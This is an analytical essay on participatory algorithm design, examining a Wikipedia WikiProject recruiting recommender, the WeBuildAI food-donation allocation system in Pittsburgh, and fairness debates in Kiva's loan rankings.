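The researchers posted on the discussion pages of 23 active WikiProjects to ask whether the projects wanted new members, how they recruited them and what they needed to know about a candidate. Fifty-nine members of 17 projects replied, and 29 of them said explicitly that they were interested in recruiting. The researchers relied on earlier studies to understand the interests of the other two stakeholders, newcomers and Wikipedia as a whole.

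Organizers most clearly wanted control over invitations. Software could have sent these automatically and even assigned mentors, but organizers objected, and one criticized the idea of using an algorithm to "coldly spam invites". The researchers used a version of value dams and flows and treated this objection as a dam, which ruled out full automation. The software would only suggest people, and an organizer would decide whom to invite. Organizers had also asked to see candidates' records and the reasoning behind each suggestion, so the table of recommendations showed both.

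Many organizers preferred recruits with some experience, who already knew Wikipedia's complicated rules and could contribute quickly. But Wikipedia was short of active editors and needed to keep its beginners, who also had more to gain from a mentor. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, a summary by GroupLens, the Minnesota laboratory behind the project, explains that the team included beginners in the recommendations because retaining them was so important to Wikipedia. In effect, the researchers let this need outweigh the preference for experience, but treated the organizers' objection to automation as decisive.

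The researchers then defined who counted as a newcomer. Candidates needed at least five edits in the previous month and could not have edited a WikiProject's page before. Those with 5 to 99 edits in total were "inexperienced newcomers" and those with 100 to 999 were "experienced newcomers". The researchers excluded anyone with more because they reasoned that such editors had settled habits and probably already knew about WikiProjects. They ranked the two groups separately because experienced newcomers might have taken all the top places in a single ranking.

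### Four ways to find a match

People also disagreed about what makes a newcomer a good match for a project. Research on 15 years of WikiProject history had found that newcomers did well if they shared a project's interests or had personal ties to its members. Some organizers trusted only shared interests. One wrote that talking to military history editors was not enough to show an interest in military history. The researchers used both criteria, running four algorithms in parallel, two for each.

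- **Rule-based.** This algorithm counts a candidate's recent edits to articles within the project's scope.
- **Category-based.** This algorithm describes each editor and each project by twelve numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of Wikipedia's top-level subject categories. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when their interests are in similar proportions.
- **Bonds-based.** This algorithm counts how often a candidate has written on the personal discussion pages of the project's members.
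- **Co-edit-based.** This algorithm looks for candidates who have edited the same articles as current members. Its model was SuggestBot, an older program that recommends articles to editors.

The co-edit algorithm measures the similarity between a candidate who has edited the set of articles A and a member who has edited the set B as

similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (√|A| × √|B|)

The numerator is the number of articles both have edited, and the denominator corrects for how much each has edited overall. If a candidate has edited 25 articles and shares 10 of them with a member who has edited 100, their similarity is 10 / (5 × 10) = 0.2. If the member had edited 10,000 articles, the same overlap would give only 0.02, since someone who edits that much overlaps with almost everybody.

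Each batch contained about a dozen names, with several from each algorithm. An organizer could sort the table, open a candidate's discussion page, rate the match and send an invitation with one click. Most organizers who sent invitations rewrote the standard message first.

### What changed after feedback

The researchers delivered four batches over six months. After the first, organizers pointed out that some candidates were vandals or had received warnings or blocks. The algorithms were based only on how much people edited and where, so the researchers added a filter for such editors. They also rewrote the explanations to say what each person might contribute to the project, instead of citing research on why a type of editor tends to stay. They withdrew the category-based and bonds-based algorithms, whose logic had confused some organizers.

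After the second batch, Zhu and colleagues raised the thresholds. The rule-based algorithm, for example, now required five recent edits to the project's articles instead of one. The category-based algorithm returned with a new explanation. They do not mention bringing back the bonds-based algorithm, so the organizers who doubted personal ties seem to have prevailed, although the historical research contradicted their view.

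*Recommendations for WikiProjects* (2017), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, quotes several organizers who used the tool. Most were enthusiastic, but a member of Women in Red, a project about Wikipedia's coverage of women, found the early versions hard to interpret and said they listed many people who had written about women for years but obviously didn't want to join. Later versions gave more information about candidates' interests. The complaint reflects a limitation of all four algorithms, which infer from people's editing that they would like to join a group.

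### Whom the organizers invited

Twenty-six organizers from 39 projects signed up, and 16 of them, representing 18 projects, actively used the tool. Zhu and colleagues took positive comments from these organizers and some invited editors as evidence of acceptance. This evidence is fairly weak, because people who keep using a tool are likely to approve of it. Comments from the ten organizers who dropped out would have been more informative.

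The researchers measured accuracy by asking organizers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each candidate fitted the project, and by counting the invitations organizers sent. Organizers received 385 recommendations, gave 229 ratings and sent 100 invitations.

| Algorithm | Average rating | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit-based | 2.76 | 28% |
| Bonds-based | 2.33 | 22% |
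| Category-based | 2.36 | 16% |

The simplest algorithm clearly did best, and the differences among the other three were not statistically significant. The comparison is not quite fair, however. The bonds-based algorithm apparently ran only in the first batch, before the researchers had filtered out vandals and improved the explanations, while the rule-based algorithm ran in all four batches and benefited from both changes. The category-based algorithm was handicapped by having only twelve categories for the whole encyclopedia, so it could probably distinguish a historian from a chemist, but not someone interested in battles from someone interested in costume.

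Organizers invited 34 percent of the experienced newcomers and 32 percent of the inexperienced ones, and rated the two groups almost identically, at 2.85 and 2.88. (Both percentages are higher than 100 out of 385, or 26 percent, perhaps because they cover only candidates whom organizers rated.) Many organizers had said they preferred experience, but this seems to have mattered less once they were looking at a particular beginner with relevant edits. If the researchers had followed the survey literally, organizers would never have seen the inexperienced newcomers.

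Organizers' ratings of newcomers only roughly predicted whom they invited. They almost never invited anyone they had rated 1 or 2, but for reasons Zhu and colleagues could not explain, they also left out 35 percent of the people they had rated 5.

### Whether the invitations helped

To measure the impact on the community, the researchers compared six groups of newcomers. They counted each person's edits to the project's articles in the week before and the week after the recommendation or message. The table shows how much of its earlier editing each group kept up, according to the researchers' statistical model.

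| Group | Experienced newcomers | Inexperienced newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm matched them to a project | 2% | 1% |
| Matched, but received nothing | 38% | 18% |
| Recommended, and an organizer invited them | 81% | 19% |
| Recommended, but no organizer invited them | 33% | 9% |
| Matched, and a researcher sent a standard invitation | 33% | 12% |
| Matched, and a researcher sent a thank-you note | 4% | 34% |

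Editing dropped in every group, as it usually does among newcomers. It dropped less among matched newcomers than among unmatched ones, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that the algorithms can identify promising recruits. But the algorithms mostly selected people who had already worked on a project's subject or with its members, so those people would be expected to do more of the same work the following week.

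The main finding is that editing fell by 19 percent among experienced newcomers who received an invitation from an organizer, compared with 62 percent among those who received nothing. The difference between these declines is 43 percentage points, though Zhu and colleagues call it a 43 percent increase. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 13 to 74 points.

It is also unclear whether the invitation caused the difference, because organizers chose whom to invite. They could read a candidate's history first and may have picked the most committed people. If invitations had no effect and organizers picked the most committed third of each list, a similar group from which nobody had picked should keep up about 49 percent of its editing, since a third of its members would be at 81 percent and two-thirds at 33. The matched newcomers who received nothing kept up 38 percent (confidence interval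 21 to 56), so the data are compatible with this explanation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, along with others such as the organizer's mentoring, reputation or choice of words. They propose having organizers name everyone they would invite, then deciding at random who gets an invitation.

In the last two batches, the researchers ran a randomized test in which they chose matched newcomers at random and sent them a standard invitation from the lead researcher's account. This resembled the impersonal recruiting that organizers had rejected, and it had no detectable effect. The result fits the organizers' view that an invitation should come from someone in the project, but the confidence interval for experienced newcomers is wide, from a 46-point loss to a 36-point gain. The estimates for thank-you notes are also noisy. The notes appear to have nearly ended the project work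 of experienced newcomers and almost doubled that of inexperienced ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the invited editors neglected the rest of Wikipedia. They found no sign of it, though these estimates were even less precise.

For inexperienced newcomers, an organizer's invitation made no visible difference (19 percent against 18). One told an organizer that they couldn't help because they couldn't find the project page. Although the separate ranking had given beginners an equal chance of being invited, they were less likely to benefit. An evaluation of accuracy alone would have made the tool appear to serve both groups equally well. Zhu and colleagues suggest sending inexperienced newcomers first to the Teahouse, a help forum for new editors.

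Wikimedia later tested another way to support beginners, a homepage that suggests easy, medium and hard editing tasks. According to The Signpost (2024), the team randomly showed newly registered accounts either a notification about the homepage or the standard interface. One analysis measured the effect of the notification, whether or not people visited the homepage. Nobody picked the promising newcomers beforehand, so this design avoids the main weakness of the WikiProject study.

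### Who settled the trade-offs

In *WeBuildAI*, a later project in which participants built an algorithm themselves, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) criticized value-sensitive algorithm design because the designers still interpret what stakeholders say and make the trade-offs.

The researchers did not survey newcomers before the design and could not survey "Wikipedia as a whole", so they relied on published studies to represent both. They also decided that organizers' doubts about beginners did not amount to a veto, set the limits of 100 and 1,000 edits, and chose to measure success by the number of edits. The survey results were also open to interpretation. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) reports that organizers valued personal connections with newcomers, whereas the 2018 account emphasizes organizers who thought such connections proved little.

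But if the researchers had left the trade-offs to the organizers who answered the survey, a vote might have excluded beginners altogether, because many organizers wanted experienced recruits. The researchers protected this absent group, as value-sensitive design recommends, and the organizers' later invitations suggested that including beginners was reasonable. Organizers could also ignore any recommendation, so misinterpreting their views did little damage. Newcomers had no comparable safeguard, because those the algorithms did not recommend would never know it.

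To defend their choices better, the researchers would have needed to be more open about them during the project. Organizers could comment on the plan and the recommendations, but they had trouble understanding the algorithms, and Zhu and colleagues admit that this kept organizers from participating fully. The researchers also say they know of no systematic way to turn people's comments into changes to an algorithm, or to combine the views of many people who disagree. Running four algorithms side by side postponed the disagreement about matching, which organizers then partly resolved by rejecting what they found confusing. They could have rejected a useful algorithm because it was poorly explained.

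### Nine months for a hundred invitations

The design, deployment and evaluation took nine months, and Zhu and colleagues concede that their method may take more resources than ordinary machine learning. The algorithm that performed best was little more than a count of recent edits. One organizer came close to describing it in the initial survey, proposing to invite anyone who had a couple of hundred edits on military history and had been active in the past two weeks. Following this suggestion and adding a filter for vandals might have achieved most of the benefit within weeks.

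That is easier to see in hindsight, and much of the time went into research, such as testing three other algorithms and comparing six groups. Feedback also uncovered problems that the survey had missed, including the vandals. The study shows that the method can produce a tool that some organizers like. But it didn't compare that tool with a recommender that engineers had built without consulting anyone, so it doesn't show whether the method produces a better tool than a less demanding process would.

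The researchers tried to expand the tool's use through the 2017 Signpost article, which offered it to more WikiProjects and invited interested organizers to contact one of the researchers on their discussion page. The article's sample table, with superheroes as the editors, included one with a single edit and another with more than 28,000, so the limits on experience may have differed between versions. There seems to be no public record of the tool in use after the study. *WikiProject recommender service* is a separate request on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia tracks software work, for a system to connect editors with projects that match their interests. It was still open in May 2026, and nobody had assigned it a priority. Its list of things that might help includes an objective definition of "interest".

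The method outlasted the tool. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), a team that included all four original researchers, used it in *Keeping Community in the Loop* to study ORES, a machine-learning system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits and articles. They interviewed 16 people, including editors, software developers and Halfaker, who had built ORES and was also an author of the study. The team kept him out of the analysis to limit the conflict of interest. They identified five values that the stakeholder groups shared, including reducing the work of maintaining Wikipedia, engaging positively with diverse editors and, as in the WikiProject survey, leaving the final authority to human judgment. Newcomers have a great deal at stake in how ORES works, because it can mistake their good edits for vandalism, but the team found them especially difficult to recruit.

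## Food donations in Pittsburgh: models that vote for their makers

In value-sensitive algorithm design, such as the work on Wikipedia, designers make the trade-offs between stakeholders. WeBuildAI was an attempt to let stakeholders make these trade-offs. Lee and colleagues had each participant build a small model of their own judgment, and the models then voted on every decision on the participants' behalf. They tried this over a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that moves surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations that can use it.

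### Need against driving distance

When a grocery store has food about to expire, it calls the charity. A dispatcher on the charity's staff picks a recipient organization, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and posts the trip on an app where volunteer drivers can sign up. On a busy day, each dispatcher places more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, or thought first of organizations they had recently sent food to. As a result, 20 percent of recipient organizations got 70 percent of the donations, although nobody intended this.

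The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and distribute food more fairly. Lee and colleagues define equity as giving donations to recipients with greater need, and efficiency as a short distance between donor and recipient. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest organization would save volunteers' time but send more food to places that need it less. Choosing the neediest would mean longer drives and more work to find drivers. The staff were unsure how to balance equity and efficiency, so they were willing to ask other people.

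The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers selected from those who replied. The initial 23 participants were three staff members (everyone who oversaw the matching), eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six people from donor organizations, counting a couple who took part together as one. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions: all three staff members, five of the six volunteers, five of the eight recipient representatives, but only two of the six donors.

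### Two ways to record a judgment

The researchers first chose the factors that the models would consider. From earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders about fair allocation, they kept the factors that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. The eight factors were travel time, the number of clients an organization serves, its clients' access to fresh food, neighborhood income, neighborhood poverty rate, the time since the organization's last donation, its total donations in the past three months, and the type of food. Interviewees also considered it important that an organization could hand out food quickly, but the researchers did not include this factor. They deliberately left out addresses and types of organization, which might have led people to guess at the clients' race or age.

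In the first session, participants saw pairs of imaginary recipients with randomly generated characteristics and chose which should get a donation. Each person did this 40 to 50 times while thinking aloud. The researchers then fitted a *random utility model*, which treats each choice as a comparison of two scores that contain some random noise:

uᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x + noise

Here x is the list of a recipient's characteristics, and βᵢ is the list of weights that person i gives them. The product βᵢ · x multiplies each characteristic by its weight and adds up the results, much as a social media feed adds up weighted predictions. The noise follows a normal distribution, which makes this a Thurstone-Mosteller model. If the noise in each score is independent and has standard deviation σ, the probability that person i chooses x over y is

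P(x over y) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − y) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. A computer searches for the weights that best explain the person's choices. The score stands for the good that a donation would do in that person's opinion, not for any benefit to the person.

In the second session, participants could write their own rules by giving points to different levels of each factor, for example 20 points for a very poor neighborhood and 5 for an average one. They tried their rules on a few pairs. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain their learned models. One volunteer had noticed sometimes favoring large organizations and sometimes small ones. While writing rules, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the new pairs to check whether they could stick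 to that decision.

In the third session, the 15 remaining participants compared their two models without knowing which was which. A researcher showed them graphs of both and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answer. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their rules. For the 14 participants with complete data, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83 percent of answers on 50 new pairs, and the rules 78 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the learned models, because many participants had updated those models after writing their rules. For one participant, the learned model was right only 56 percent of the time and the rules 80 percent.

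Some participants chose between their own rules and a learned model for reasons other than accuracy. A shelter director chose his rules, which predicted 76 percent of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90 percent, because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member chose the learned model. Her rules emphasized income and poverty, but her answers to pairwise comparisons emphasized travel time because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She found the rules appealing as an ideal but considered the learned model more practical.

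So the method of asking partly determined what people seemed to value. Because the project didn't rely only on pairwise choices, the shelter director and the staff member could at least see the gap and decide which model should vote for them.

### From two people's weights to a ranking

Suppose a bakery has a carload of bread, and three organizations could take it. This example uses invented numbers and only three of the eight factors. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for a 60-minute drive, a 60 percent poverty rate or 12 weeks since the last donation. A dispatcher's model weights travel time at −5, poverty at 2 and waiting at 3. A volunteer's model weights them at −3, 5 and 2.

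| Organization | Travel time | Poverty rate | Weeks waiting | Dispatcher's score | Volunteer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church pantry | 12 min (0.2) | 12% (0.2) | 6 (0.5) | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Shelter | 24 min (0.4) | 30% (0.5) | 6 (0.5) | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| Distant pantry | 48 min (0.8) | 48% (0.8) | 3 (0.25) | −1.65 | 2.10 |

The dispatcher's score for the shelter, for instance, is −5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The dispatcher's model ranks the church pantry first, then the shelter, then the distant pantry. The volunteer's model ranks the shelter first, then the distant pantry, then the church pantry.

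WeBuildAI combines such rankings using the *Borda rule*. With m options, each voter gives m − k points to the option in place k, so with three options, first place gets 2 points, second place 1 and last place none. The shelter gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, the church pantry 2 + 0 = 2 and the distant pantry 0 + 1 = 1. The shelter wins, although the dispatcher would have preferred the church pantry.

The rule uses only the order of the scores. The volunteer's model scores the shelter only 0.2 higher than the distant pantry. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the volunteer would choose the shelter in 56 percent of direct comparisons. The vote counts this slight preference as much as the dispatcher's much stronger one.

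### Who got how many votes

The researchers asked participants whether every group should have equal influence, and all but one said that influence should depend on people's roles. On average, participants gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Donors also ranked themselves last or tied for last. Participants reasoned that staff understood the whole operation, while donors' involvement ended once the food left the building.

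The members of each group shared its votes equally. The staff group had only three members, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for someone from a recipient organization. In the bread example, if the dispatcher has 15.3 votes and the volunteer 3.2, the church pantry wins with about 31 points to the shelter's 22.

This makes the result less of a collective compromise than it appears. The staff's models weighted travel time and the last donation much more heavily than anything else, while the other groups' models tended to weight the factors more evenly. Participants had agreed to the staff's influence, which gives it some legitimacy. But the three staff members whose past decisions had produced the lopsided distribution held nearly half the votes on how to correct it.

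The dispatchers also kept the final decision. For each donation, their screen shows the twelve highest-ranked organizations, with each one's Borda score next to the maximum possible and its average rank in each stakeholder group. It also highlights any factor on which an organization is in the top tenth. Nearly all participants were glad that a person would decide, since a dispatcher knows things that aren't in the data, such as which organization loves peaches and bakes pies with them. Seven asked to see each group's first choice too, because the top twelve often included none of them. The group rankings are meant to show dispatchers what the other stakeholders think, and one staff member said she might use them to break ties.

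### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm, with all 23 models, on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed over five months in 2018. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' actual decisions and with random choices among eligible recipients.

| Measure | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
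| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' neighborhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas, and shortened the typical trip. The conflict between need and distance that had motivated the project hardly appears in these results, because the dispatchers' choices had left room to improve on both at once.

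It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from participation. The random program distributed donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, because it chose organizations at random. Participation may better explain why the algorithm directed food to poorer areas, which random choice did not do. But all the participants agreed that more poverty should count in an organization's favor, and an engineer would probably have guessed that without asking them. The fairest comparison would have been with a simple formula, written in an afternoon, that combined distance, poverty and time since the last donation. Without that comparison, the test shows that the algorithm beat hurried dispatchers, but not that a year of participation was necessary to do so.

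The measures of evenness also compare organizations rather than the people they serve. The recipient organizations in the study served between 20 and 500 clients a month, so giving each the same number of donations would leave some clients with far more food than others. Participants disagreed about whether larger or smaller organizations should get priority, and most gave size little weight.

Past records also couldn't show whether an organization would have accepted the food or a volunteer would have agreed to drive. The simulation excluded organizations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but dispatchers face other constraints too.

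### Trust, and what the staff learned

All participants said the charity's openness and concern for fairness had improved their view of both the algorithm and the charity. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, several of them after learning how hard the choices were. One volunteer at first doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions, but came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how well the models predicted the volunteer's own answers.

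Transparency could also reduce trust. Another volunteer cared most about food access, income and poverty, and discovered that the staff gave these factors little weight. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed to it, but she trusted the charity less. She also wondered whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had.

These reports come from interviews with the people who built the algorithm, after the least interested participants had probably left. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. That is a sensible reason, but it would not apply to the hundreds of organizations and drivers who never met them. The study does not show whether an algorithm built by 23 people seems any fairer to everyone else.

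The effect on the staff is more convincing, because it rests on what they could see in the graphs. Each had been deciding by their own interpretation of the charity's mission. Their models showed that some favored medium-sized organizations and others large ones, and that they disagreed about how much poverty, income and food access should count. An organization's chance of getting food had therefore depended partly on who was on duty. Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers weighted need just as heavily. One staff member suspected that she had been hearing mostly from the people who complained. The charity could have used these findings without ever running the algorithm.

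### The people who eat the food

None of the participants were clients of the recipient organizations, the people most of the food is meant for. All but one of the participants were white, and of the 16 who answered a survey about their background, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. One of the eight recipient representatives worked at an animal shelter.

Lee and colleagues give several reasons for leaving clients out. Clients usually don't know that their food came through 412 Food Rescue, so they have no experience of the process to help them judge how it affects different groups. The charity did not have their contact details, for privacy reasons, and some have no regular access to email or a phone. Staff at the recipient organizations, who know the clients, spoke for them instead. The researchers say the racial makeup of their sample reflects that of Pittsburgh's volunteers and non-profit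 staff, and they promised to recruit minority participants and clients in the next stage.

There were real practical difficulties, but clients' inexperience was a weak reason to exclude them. They may know nothing about dispatching, but they know better than anyone what it is like when a pantry runs out, or whether a neighborhood's poverty rate is a good indicator of who is hungry. Donors also had no experience of what happened after the food left their buildings, and they still got 11 percent of the votes. A pantry's staff can report some of what clients need, but they also have an interest in their own organization's supply.

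Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could exploit the system for such an interest, since each model affects many unpredictable decisions and no one controls the outcome. Their argument is convincing for any single donation, but the manager of a small pantry can still see that a high weight on small size will help small pantries over time. One manager with 3 votes out of 100 would have little influence. The risk would grow if many similar organizations joined, as they could in the open version that the researchers were considering.

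### Whether people's answers stay the same

The learned models assume that each person has stable weights and deviates from them only at random. Lee and colleagues did not test this assumption by giving people the same pair twice. The best evidence comes from research on kidney transplants, where people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues showed how to build such choices into a matching algorithm, but they advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

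Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the choices, changing the order of the patients and their characteristics. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered at least half the questions. When nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, people repeated their own answer more than 99 percent of the time. In the three controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time, and only five people were consistent throughout.

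People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to be the cause. They were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. A random utility model predicts this, as with the volunteer who narrowly preferred the shelter, so some instability is compatible with the method.

A more troubling result is that people seem to change how they decide from day to day. When the researchers trained a separate model on each session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs. Models of two different people, each trained on all of a person's sessions, agreed on 73 percent. The small gap overstates how much people change, because the same-person models had less training data. With that little data, even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed only 89 percent of the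 time, though that is still more than the 80 percent for real people.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Models trained on an individual's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. In WeBuildAI, one of the least stable people would have a model that represented them poorly, yet its vote would count as much as any other in their group.

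Some people in that study also came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what they really thought. A designer should ignore changes caused by fatigue and respect those that come from reflection, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone. WeBuildAI made this easier to judge because its participants explained their reasoning, wrote down rules and reviewed the cases where the models contradicted them. The researchers therefore knew why the volunteer had stopped caring about an organization's size.

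Adding up many people's votes can also cancel out random errors, but nearly half the votes came from three models, too few for errors to cancel reliably. Boerstler and colleagues also note that in one of their cases, people chose the first patient 53 percent of the time but departed from their usual answer about 14 percent of the time, so it is hard to be confident which patient the group preferred.

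Most participants in the kidney studies had no stake in the outcome, and Pittsburgh's dispatchers and pantry staff may well have firmer views. Sending one carload of bread to the wrong place also does far less harm than giving a kidney to the wrong patient. An organization that loses a close decision will get a higher score from most people's models next time, because it will have waited longer.

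### What a weighted sum leaves out

A linear model assumes that each additional minute of driving or percentage point of poverty counts the same as the last. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) and found that ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Several, for instance, ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, when they thought a patient's life was at risk.

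Several participants in Pittsburgh liked medium-sized organizations best, which a single weight on size cannot express. Lee and colleagues tried models that could represent this preference, along with decision trees and a neural network, but the simple linear model predicted best. They think the more complex models had too little data, since people had answered only 40 to 150 questions. If so, the linear model's better predictions are not evidence that people think in weighted sums. Participants could avoid the problem by writing explicit rules, and some chose their rules for this reason. The eight who left early did not have this option, and the final algorithm used their linear models to cast their votes.

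More recent work suggests the compromise may be unnecessary. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes two-stage models that make weaker assumptions about how people choose. These models predicted kidney decisions at least as well as other approaches. Other kidney research supports WeBuildAI's decision to give each person a separate model. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), individual models predicted people's choices better than group models did. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticizes Freedman's method because it pools everyone's answers into one set of scores, even though the answers varied greatly.

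Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify a problem that more data would not solve. Suppose two equally needy pantries are waiting for two carloads of food, and someone wants each to get one. This person can't say which pantry should get the first carload without knowing where the second will go. If the second goes to pantry A, the first should go to B, and vice versa. These two possibilities cancel out, so the person's answers look the same as those of someone who doesn't care about equality. Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no number of comparisons made one decision at a time can distinguish the two people, and that an algorithm trained on the answers may choose a rule the person would strongly reject.

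WeBuildAI partly avoids this by including past decisions in each new choice through two factors, the time since an organization's last donation and the total it received over three months. A person who wants to spread food around can therefore consistently pick the organization that has had less. But participants could not build other goals for the whole distribution into their models, such as giving a certain neighborhood at least a tenth of all donations or ensuring that no organization goes a month without food.

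### Borda among the voting rules

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it is simple. Several of them had also shown in separate theoretical work that it works well when the rankings are noisy estimates of what people really prefer, as they are here. The rule also ensures that moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts that option, and that if two groups of voters separately choose the same winner, the combined group will choose it too.

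The rule also has the well-known weakness that removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose three people rank the organizations as the dispatcher did in the bread example, two rank them as the volunteer did, and each person has one vote. The church pantry gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, and the shelter gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The shelter wins, although three of the five people prefer the church pantry. If the distant pantry, which came last, is closed that afternoon, the church pantry beats the shelter by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about either organization.

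This could happen quite often, because the list of eligible organizations changes with the time of day and the type of food. A rule that chose the option that beat every other one in pairwise comparisons would pick the church pantry in both cases, but sometimes no such option exists. Defenders of Borda can also argue that the shelter was the better compromise because nobody ranked it last. Choosing between the rules is partly a value judgment about whether a majority's preference should outweigh broad acceptability.

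Participants had a real say over the weights in their models and the votes of each group, but the researchers chose the Borda rule that turned these into decisions. Participants had little opportunity to weigh in on that choice. Five of them discussed the rule at a workshop, and the researchers interviewed others about it later. Several liked that every organization received a score, and four called the rule democratic or compared it to a voting system. When the researchers asked about alternatives, three had trouble thinking of any, and one accepted Borda for that reason.

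### Before live use

Lee and colleagues did not report any live use of the algorithm in their 2019 study. They had built the interface into software the charity already used, and participants tried it on a researcher's laptop. The researchers planned to deploy the algorithm next and study its long-term effects and stakeholders' satisfaction. They also considered letting people join at any time or update their models.

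Live use would test the effect of dispatchers' choices, which the simulation could not. In the simulation, the algorithm made every decision about past donations, but in the real system a dispatcher chooses among twelve organizations. Busy dispatchers who kept picking the familiar names from each list could bring back some of the old imbalance, even if the votes of all 23 models would have reduced it.

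## Microlending at Kiva: turning several ideas of fairness into measures

Kiva is a US non-profit that raises small loans for people with little access to banks. It has less control over who gets help than a dispatcher in Pittsburgh who decides which organization gets the food, because Kiva's lenders choose whom to fund and Kiva can only influence which loans they see. Researchers, most of them at the University of Colorado, have worked with Kiva for several years on making that selection fair. They found that even Kiva's staff mean different and partly incompatible things by fairness.

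### Who wants what from the ranking

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kiva had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries by early 2026. Most contributions are $25, so a loan usually needs many lenders. Kiva typically lists each loan for thirty days or until it is fully funded.

Lenders can search for loans with filters such as country, gender and type of business. Kiva also emails suggestions to lenders whose earlier borrowers have repaid them, and its website shows rows of loans with themes such as "Loans almost funded". In 2022 an algorithm chose ten of about twenty possible rows for each visitor, favoring those from which lenders most often added loans to their baskets. The row of personal recommendations, based on the lender's history, usually came first.

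Lenders want to find a borrower who appeals to them, and they usually want their money back. Borrowers want the loan. Outside the United States, local organizations known as lending partners handle applications and repayments. They often pay the borrower before the loan appears on the site, then rely on Kiva's lenders to replace the money. So when a loan fails to attract lenders, the borrower may already have the money, and the partner's next client loses out instead. Kiva wants to reach people whom banks neglect, but it also has to keep lenders coming back.

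### Incompatible ideas of fairness

Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Fairness*, interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams about how fairness came into their work. They sorted the answers using four ethical traditions, three of which lead to different rankings. (The consequence-based tradition takes up two rows of the table, because employees disagreed about which consequences matter.)

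| Idea of fairness | Loans it would put first | Whom it mainly favors |
|---|---|---|
| Do the most good (consequence-based) | Those with high impact scores | Borrowers and lending partners |
| Avoid losses (consequence-based) | Those most likely to be repaid | Lenders and Kiva |
| Give everyone an equal opportunity (contract-based) | Those that lenders tend to neglect | Borrowers |
| Respect lenders' judgment of who deserves a loan (character-based) | Popular loans, or ones like those the lender has chosen before | Lenders |

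Employees also talked about Kiva's duties. One argued that because Kiva wrote the algorithm that presents the loans, it isn't just a marketplace where some of them happen to fail. This is a good reason for Kiva to take responsibility for its rules, but it doesn't determine what the rules should be.

These ideas of fairness conflict in practice. Kiva found in internal research that many high-impact loans are also risky, because helping someone out of financial vulnerability can mean lending to someone who may not be able to repay. One employee thought the conflict was exaggerated, because a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again.

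Equal opportunity is ambiguous even on its own. About 80 percent of Kiva's loans have gone to women, whom other sources of finance often neglect. On Kiva, however, women's loans attract funding more easily than men's. An employee would therefore promote loans to women if they compared borrowers' chances in the world at large, but loans to men if they compared chances on Kiva.

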